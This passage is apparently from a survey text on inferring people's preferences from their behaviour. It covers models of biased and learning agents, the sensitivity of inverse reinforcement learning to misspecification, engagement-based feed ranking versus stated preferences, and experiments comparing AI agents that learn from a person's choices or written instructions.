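*Hyperbolic discounting* models temptation by multiplying the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around it.

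In one example, someone sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. A naive person who prefers the café but gives in when the donuts are near might do this. Someone who simply prefers donuts probably wouldn't, because an identical donut shop was closer to the start. A sophisticated person with the same tastes as the naive one might foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop. Someone might also take the longer route because they wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop on the way was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

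Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.
- They gave 71 people no such background and asked for explanations in their own words. The model and the participants agreed on the three likeliest explanations for each path, and both put false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.
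- They showed 50 people a walker who chose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

The 54% is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree. The walkers were also imaginary, so the experiments tested whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether it correctly infers what someone wants. The model also makes the normative assumption that a person's real preference is the one they have at a distance from the donuts. Their behaviour would look the same if the real preference were the one they have when standing outside the shop. Impulsive media use raises the same question of which preference counts as real.

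### People who are still learning

Some apparent errors come from inexperience. Someone new to a music service may play a lot of jazz before finding out they don't like it. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people whose behaviour changes as they learn, and found that this change can itself be informative.

In the simplest example, one button gives an apple and another gives a banana, but with probability ε a button gives the other fruit instead. At ε = 0.5 the buttons do the same thing, so if someone knows this, their choices can't be used to infer which fruit they prefer. A learner starts out not knowing what the buttons do. If they get an apple and press the same button again, they probably like apples, and if they try the other button, they probably don't. This reaction is equally informative whatever ε is.

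Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer gets this wrong. They used a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. An observer who knew that the person was learning, but was wrong about the details of the learning rule, usually did much better. For one learner, the probability was at least 20% in most of the settings they tried.

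In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can learn from two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. If such a learner tries several film genres and settles on thrillers, the observer can do almost as well as the learner by assuming the learner's latest choice is best. But no method can reliably determine how much more the learner likes thrillers than comedies, because someone who likes comedies nearly as much may behave the same way.

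The other kind of learner ends up choosing by the logit formula. They still watch an occasional comedy, and the proportions show how large the difference in reward is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if β is known, an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant by counting how often the learner makes each choice. The method assumes that the occasional comedy reflects logit noise, but the person may like variety, so the observer has to judge which explanation is right.

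### Learning the biases from data

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include in their model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried instead to learn the planner from demonstrations. They used a *differentiable planner*, a planning program whose internal numbers a computer can adjust gradually to fit the data.

Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But differentiable planners only approximate good planning, and using one instead of an exact planner reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases. The loss came from the differentiable planners available in 2019, so better ones could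 make the approach more attractive.

Better planners wouldn't remove the need for normative assumptions, because a program that can represent any planner can also represent −p. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising compromise, in which the learned planner starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to the person's behaviour. This makes the search more likely to end near p than near −p.

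### When mistakes are informative

Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if we know what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed this by simulating people with a range of biases, each of which changes one part of how a rational planner calculates:

| Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Decision noise | Use the logit formula instead of always taking the best action |
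| Illusion of control | Raise each outcome's probability to a power n, then rescale, which exaggerates likely outcomes when n is above 1 |
| Optimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Count a gain r as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size as −c log(1 + r) |
| Myopia | Look only h steps ahead, or discount the future more heavily |
| Focus on peaks | Judge a path by its best moment instead of its total |

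They created 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions and gave the observer the correct model of each simulated person. With 30-step demonstrations, at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

A driving simulation shows why a bias can make preferences easier to infer. A driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much speed matters. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars in all four cases. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they go off the road to overtake. Identifying one of four reward functions takes 2 bits of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided about 1 bit, and the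 far-sighted driver's provided almost none.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues used the logit model for people with other biases, the observer could be less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a myopic walker may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. The logit model assumes that the walker considered both, so an observer using it infers that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the larger one, or more.

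Even an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one using the logit model. Confusing two kinds of myopia also did less harm than ignoring myopia. All these people were simulated and had one bias each, whereas real people have several at once, in unknown proportions.

### How much harm a wrong model does

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. They assume unlimited data and a model that can reproduce the observed behaviour. They ask whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

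| Assumed model | What is wrong with it | What we still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Only the value of β | The ranking of all policies |
| Logit | The pattern of errors, but the best action is still the likeliest in every state | The best policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the weight given to randomness | The ranking of all policies |
| Perfect optimality | Anything | No guarantee |
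| Any of these | The discount factor or the dynamics | No guarantee |

A client who sometimes clicks on the wrong flight fits the second row, but the myopic walker doesn't, because their most likely action is the wrong one.

The first row holds because a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. That was not true for the assistant in the flight example, because it had only one booking to learn from and had fixed the utility of $100 at one unit.

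The last row is worrying because researchers often pick a discount factor for convenience. But Skalse and Abate's test requires the best policies to match exactly, and a slightly wrong discount factor might still give nearly the right ones. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, and concluded that very mild misspecification can still cause very large errors.

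Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one equally pessimistic result and one more hopeful one. They measure the error in a behavioural model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This divergence is zero when the model gives each action the same probability as the person does.

The pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, Hong and colleagues can describe a person who differs from the model by as little as we like, but whose reward function is very far from the one we would infer. This person follows the model except for a strong attraction to the exact actions in the record, such as turning the wheel by 12.07 degrees, whatever their destination. The affected angles include every recorded action but cover such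 a narrow range that the KL divergence stays tiny. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is unlikely to exist.

The hopeful result puts a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the weights. Halving the error in the behavioural model halves the limit. The result requires the probabilities to be *strongly log-concave* in the weights. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple 3-by-3 grid where this fails, because going up is the best move when the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

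Hong and colleagues also tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Ten people played, and they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of imitation increased, and no small error in the model led to a disastrous inference.

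This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and the final model in the series was the imitation program that had produced the data. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward function. Skalse and Abate don't assume this, and in their analysis a wrong discount factor causes errors partly because so many reward functions fit the same behaviour. An assistant that estimates only the value of an hour is closer to the case Hong and colleagues studied, while a system like Google's, with a separate reward for every road segment, is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

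### Testing a conclusion against several models

Since we can't be sure which behavioural model is right, we should check whether our conclusion depends on it:

1. List plausible ways in which the person might differ from the standard model. They might be noisier than we assumed, misinformed, short-sighted, still learning, or unaware of some options.
2. Estimate the person's preferences under each model.
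3. Discard a model if it predicts new choices clearly worse than the others.
4. Compare what the remaining models recommend doing.
5. Simulate people with known preferences who err in each of these ways, apply the standard method to their behaviour, and measure how wrong it is.

We can try this on the client who took a faster flight 7 times out of 10 when it cost $200 more, and 4 times out of 10 when it cost $300 more. The faster flight always saved eight hours. Four models give these results:

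| Assumption about the client | Value of an hour | Most they should pay to save eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, with β estimated from the choices | $33 | $268 |
| Logit, with β fixed at 0.2 | $44 | $351 |
| Logit, but they overlook the faster flight one time in five | $38 | $300 |
| Logit, but they think the faster flight saves only six hours | $45 | $357 |

Prediction hardly helps us choose between these models. Three of them match the observed proportions exactly, so they make the 20 choices equally probable. The model with β fixed at 0.2 makes those choices about half as probable, which isn't enough to reject it. Even with more data, the best predictor may not be the best guide to what someone wants. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

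Comparing the models' recommendations is more useful than comparing their estimates. Under all four models, paying $250 to save eight hours is worthwhile and paying $400 is not, so the assistant doesn't need to know which model is right at those prices. It does matter at $320, where the recommendations differ.

The list in step 1 matters most, because the test can't reveal a problem with a model that nobody thought of. It should include mistakes about which options the person had, since Skalse and Abate cite work showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic. For step 5, we can move gradually from the standard model towards an imitation of the person's real behaviour, as Hong and colleagues did in Lunar Lander. If the inferred preference jumps after a small change in the model, we shouldn't rely on it, even if the standard model fits the data well.

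## Reading preferences from clicks and engagement

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or songs to show each user, are probably the largest use of preferences inferred from behaviour. Social media algorithms alone recommend content to billions of people every day, as Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) note in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. Most of these algorithms rely on a very simple behavioural model in which people want to see whatever they engage with.

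A platform influences the engagement data it collects, because it decides what its users see. But it usually picks posts to keep people engaged rather than to learn about their preferences, so the data has gaps. Similarly, if a client has only ever flown routes where the cheapest flight was also the fastest, their bookings can't show whether they care more about price or speed.

### How a feed scores posts

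X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For you" feed. According to *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = w₁ P(like) + w₂ P(reply) + w₃ P(repost) + …

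In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The weights matter a great deal. In that version of the code, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27:

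| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo.

This score works like a utility function with predicted actions as its features, but the company chooses the weights. Milli and colleagues explain that platforms compare ranking algorithms in experiments to find those that keep users coming back. The formula also gives friendly and angry replies the same weight.

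Feeds count some negative signals. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of X's code from December 2026, Mick reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a predicted lack of interest. With these weights, a 1% chance that the user isn't interested cancels a 79% chance of a like.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that cared only about its users could go wrong by maximising engagement. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but a guest who finishes the chips may love them or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

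In their model, two selves share control of each user. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each post while interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each post it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from later posts, but it can't leave until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self.

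On average, the reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) posts, and the impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p). This gives

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Impulsive scrolling adds to the first total and subtracts from the second. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the net value would be negative.

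For example, let v be 1.5 and W be 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts read per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Too hard to put down | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second feed is worth seven times as much to the user as the third, but both produce visits of the same length, so a platform that measures only length can't tell them apart. In the last three rows, the platform sees engagement rise as the feed gets harder to put down, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

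Appealing to the impulsive self can benefit the user, because posts that are hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the net value rises from 5 to 6 and engagement also rises. Above 0.5, engagement keeps rising but the net value falls. Visits are longest, at about 18.6 posts, when p is 0.9 and the net value has fallen to zero.

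Engagement can mislead even without an impulsive self, because v doesn't appear in the formula for the number of posts read. With p at 0, a feed with q = 0.95 and v = 1.2 doubles the length of a visit from 10 posts to 20 but lowers its net value from 5 to 4. Maximising engagement serves the user only when it lengthens visits by keeping the reflective self interested and doesn't make each post worth much less.

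In the model, only the reflective self's preferences count as real, which is a normative assumption like the one in the donut shop example. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates p might keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off, so even the decision to open the app wouldn't show that they benefit from it.

### Comparing feeds with what users say

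Testing whether engagement ranking gives people what they want requires a measure of their preferences other than engagement, so Milli and colleagues asked users directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

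The table gives the effect of the algorithm compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
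| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so their revealed preference was for it. When asked, users preferred it only slightly overall, and preferred it less than the alternative for political tweets. The evidence that engagement ranking picks political tweets users don't want is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it picks unwanted posts in general.

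The audit measured people's reactions at one point in time, so it can't show how the algorithm affects them over months. Participants came from an online crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Rating 20 tweets in a row is also quite unlike scrolling past most of them.

Epstein and colleagues compared people's X feeds with their broader values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then correlated each user's ranking of the values with their ranking in the posts that the algorithm promoted from accounts the user followed. A correlation of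 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Posts compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

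People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched those values least. The overall correlation between value match and promotion was −0.15. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain this. People often reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm gives replies a lot of weight. Likes and reposts agreed well with users' values. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), is therefore wrong to report that users engage more with content they disagree with.

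The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers recorded only about 65 replies, 6.8% of the engagement in their data. X has also changed its algorithm since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, told users in August 2026 that angry replies had been the biggest source of "ragebait". Bier said that X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15 the month before, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Mick found that X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and may no longer give them credit for the replies.

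A person's values may also differ from what they want to read. Someone can care deeply about protecting nature and still open X to read about football. The comparison by Milli and colleagues is more direct in this respect because they asked about particular tweets.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured stated and revealed preferences in the same people. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, giving more to the kinds of content they would like in an ideal feed. They engaged with unreliable sources about as much as with reliable ones, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones.

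The researchers then interviewed 20 participants, who arranged a feed for an imaginary person from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy theory once and then getting a flood of similar posts.

We can't tell from this how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't show one. Their test for a gap was also fairly loose. People passed if they engaged with unreliable news and then gave that kind of content at most one coin in ten, but a person who wants a little of something may well click on it when it appears.

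All three studies rely on people's statements to measure what they want, and people may say what makes them look good. For example, they may tell a researcher that they prefer accurate news to celebrity gossip because it sounds better. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having participants arrange a feed for somebody else. But that measures what people think others should see, which may be even more high-minded than what they claim to want themselves. The studies show that engagement and statements disagree, but we need further evidence to decide which is closer to the truth in a given case.

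### Users who steer the algorithm

Engagement is harder to interpret when users know that an algorithm is tracking it. They may press "like" on a song to get more of that kind, or skip one they enjoy so that it doesn't dominate their recommendations.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

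The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4. The researchers had not mentioned likes to the second group, yet its members used them less than people who got no information. Participants were therefore probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Those people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3 more songs within five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they did similar things on real platforms, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

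A like given to steer the algorithm is partly an instruction, which makes it closer to a stated preference. If a listener skips a song they enjoy because they want to hear fewer songs like it, the platform wrongly infers that they dislike it, but still does what they wanted. The mistake does harm if the listener has misunderstood the algorithm, or if the platform uses the same data for something else. Because users adapt their behaviour to the algorithm, data collected under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under another. To infer tastes from a like, we would need to know what the user believes a like does.

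### Feeds that change their users

Feeds can also change the preferences they measure. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching on the algorithm made users' opinions on political issues more conservative, but had no significant effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other side. The change persisted after users returned to the chronological feed (Nature Asia, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes*, 2026). Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to users still following accounts they had started following because of the algorithm.

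These results make the audits harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed to represent what users had deliberately chosen, but they acknowledge that the algorithm influences whom people follow. If the algorithm has already led users to follow angrier accounts, a comparison with that feed understates its effect. Epstein and colleagues have a similar problem, because the accounts whose posts matched users' values may have helped form those values.

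A feed can also drift without anyone's preferences changing. If someone angrily replies to one post, the algorithm shows them more like it, which gives them more to reply to. Their growing record of engagement seems to confirm the platform's first inference that they like such posts, although it comes from a habit of answering insults. Occasionally showing this user something quite different could reveal what else they like. Data alone can't settle the separate question of whether to respect preferences that a feed has helped to create.

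### Ranking by what people say they want

The most direct remedy is to ask people which posts they want and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's.

But it achieved this mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. A feed ranked by users' answers could therefore echo their views more than one ranked by engagement. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side.

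The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study stayed politically mixed, about as much as the engagement ranking. But 30% of the participants were independents, and the researchers made sure the 15 posts covered both sides. Milli and colleagues had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so they couldn't test whether users would welcome polite posts from their opponents.

Khambatta and colleagues tested the idea with live recommendations. They first had 898 people rate how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both ratings from people's reactions to other articles. They then gave 6,488 new participants one recommendation each, based on one of the two predictions or chosen at random. In the 2,504 cases where the two predictions pointed to different articles, the results were:

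| | Recommended what they actually wanted | Recommended what they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less and enjoyed the articles less, but felt better off. We would expect this pattern if two selves wanted different things. It also makes flattery a less likely explanation, since participants admitted enjoying the worthier articles less. Still, every measure except clicks was self-reported, and even the "actual" preferences were ratings, not clicks. One article also can't show whether people would keep using such a service for months.

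Some platforms already use surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. But rankings still rely mostly on engagement, partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks and so harder to predict, and partly because platforms earn money from the time people spend on them.

### Sliders and a choice of algorithm

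Asking users about their values takes fewer answers than asking them about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users set a weight for each of Schwartz's values, then reordered their feeds by how strongly each post expressed those values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. This shows that the controls work, but a feed that matches someone's settings won't necessarily make them better off.

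The settings also depend on which values the designers offer. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a similar tool with a large library of values drawn from several systems. Participants who selected "Knowledge, informativeness" usually asked for more of it, while those who selected "Adherence to norms" often asked for less. Participants who saw the whole library gave significantly different weights to 18 values than those who saw only one system. Someone who can't find the value they have in mind may raise a similar one instead, so we shouldn't treat a slider as a direct measure of what a person cares about.

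Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers", where people see only posts that agree with their values, would be a "very scary and dark reality". Epstein also speculated that many people want to see a range of views, but users of such a tool couldn't ask for that because it isn't one of the 19 values.

Platforms could instead let people choose between whole algorithms, but this helps only if people can tell which one serves them better. Schleef (2026) tested whether they can in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*. Participants chose from lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by the participant's taste for risk, which Schleef had measured beforehand. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform to provide, and it led people to choose ones with lower average prizes.

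After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could pay to raise their chance of getting the better one for the last ten rounds. On average they were willing to pay, but the amount was only weakly related to how much the better algorithm was worth to them. Their task was also easier than that of most feed users, because they were shown the prizes and odds of every lottery, and feed users have no comparable information about what an hour of scrolling was worth.

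## Combining what people say with what they do

What people engage with in a feed often differs from what they say they want, and both are imperfect evidence of their preferences. A system with both kinds of evidence must decide how much to trust each, or use one to correct the other. Assistants face the same problem. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller didn't think to mention layovers, but their past bookings might have shown that they avoid them.

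### An instruction against 13 choices

Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to find out whether an agent learns more from people's choices or from their written instructions. Participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then had at least a minute to write an instruction describing how they liked to choose, and could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they answered 13 more similar questions, without knowing that the researchers would compare their answers with an agent's predictions.

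The agents were copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the participant's first 13 choices, another saw only the instruction, and each predicted the second 13 choices. Participants had a reason to write well because their bonus could depend on what either agent chose for them. The researchers excluded people who had pasted in text or written nothing informative, which left 267 participants.

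| What the agent saw | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The choices added nine percentage points to the baseline and the instruction added six. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. A standard logit model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, about the same as the agent.

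Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instruction. The agent learned less from two choices on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better.

Several later questions were slightly altered versions of earlier ones, which favoured choice data because an agent could do well by assuming that people would choose the same way again. An instruction might hold up better when the new decisions are less like the old ones.

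### What the instructions left out

Claude's own instructions did nearly as well as the raw choices, so a written description can convey most of the information in the choices. The participants could consult the same choices, but their instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. Participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". The quality of the writing also mattered when Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, which predicted 71% of choices from its own instructions and 74% from Claude's.

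Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. The agent given the choices did better for 46% of participants, and the agent given the instruction did better for 28%. There was no difference for the rest.

Choice data had the largest advantage for people who violated expected utility theory in ways that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. If we divide both probabilities by four, they face a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. This divides both expected utilities by four, so their preference shouldn't change, but many people switch to the chance of the larger prize.

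Each participant could show up to four such reversals. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. For each additional reversal, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more to explain, because they would need to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value money.

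### When the two sources disagree

Participants also decided which agent would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which isn't reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most people picked the agent they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. An assistant could avoid relying on such beliefs by setting aside some of the client's past choices and checking which source predicts them better.

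An assistant with both sources still has to decide what to do when they conflict. The two agents made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both sources, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They attribute the difference to how the companies train their models, but did not test this. Two clients with identical histories and instructions could therefore get different bookings because their assistants run on different models.

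Lotteries also leave out the hardest cases, where a person's impulse conflicts with their considered wish. The experiment scored agents on what people later chose, so an agent that helped someone resist a temptation, as they had asked, would have been marked wrong if the person gave in. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such situations.

### General priorities and specific requests

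How much we can learn from a statement also depends on how specific it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual or creative. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. They gave up nothing by rating the responses, so the ratings are not revealed preferences in the strict sense, but they concerned real responses instead of general qualities.

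The researchers first measured each quality from the text, using, for instance, the density of numbers and capitalised words as a rough measure of how informative a response was. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them did not give noticeably higher ratings to responses that scored well on its text measure. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. Some of the apparent gap between statements and behaviour therefore came from poor measures of what people meant.

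Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature of the text, though the survey hadn't asked about it. People who had asked in passing for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this difference.

Personal information of any kind did little to improve predictions. A model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11. The contrast with the lottery experiment is probably due to the data. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, on widely varying topics, and nobody had designed the responses to reveal differences in taste. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people differed in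 stable ways, but that there were too few conversations to show how any one person differed.

### Estimating from both sources at once

Transport economists had a more formal way to combine the two sources by 1990. They fit a single logit model to real choices and survey answers together. Both sources share the same weights on features such as price and time, but the survey gets an extra number, the *scale parameter* μ, to allow for a different amount of noise. If v is the utility of an option in a real choice, the model uses μv for the same option in the survey. We then choose the weights and μ to maximise

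ln L = Σ ln P(real choice, using v) + Σ ln P(survey answer, using μv)

where the first sum runs over real choices and the second over survey answers. A value of μ above 1 means that survey answers respond more strongly to the features we recorded, and so look less random.

Suppose that travellers' purchases give weights of −0.01 for each dollar and −0.3 for each hour, while a survey gives −0.02 and −0.6. An hour is worth $30 in both, and a scale of 2 accounts for the whole difference between the weights. If a flight cost $200 more but saved eight hours, these travellers would choose it 60% of the time in reality and 69% of the time in the survey.

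Suppose instead that the purchases give a time weight of −0.2 an hour. They then imply that an hour is worth $20, while the survey still implies $30. Doubling the purchase weights gives −0.02 for price and −0.4 for time, which matches the survey on price but not on time, and no other scale matches both. The travellers seem to trade time against money differently in the survey than in their purchases, so their stated and revealed preferences differ in more than noise.

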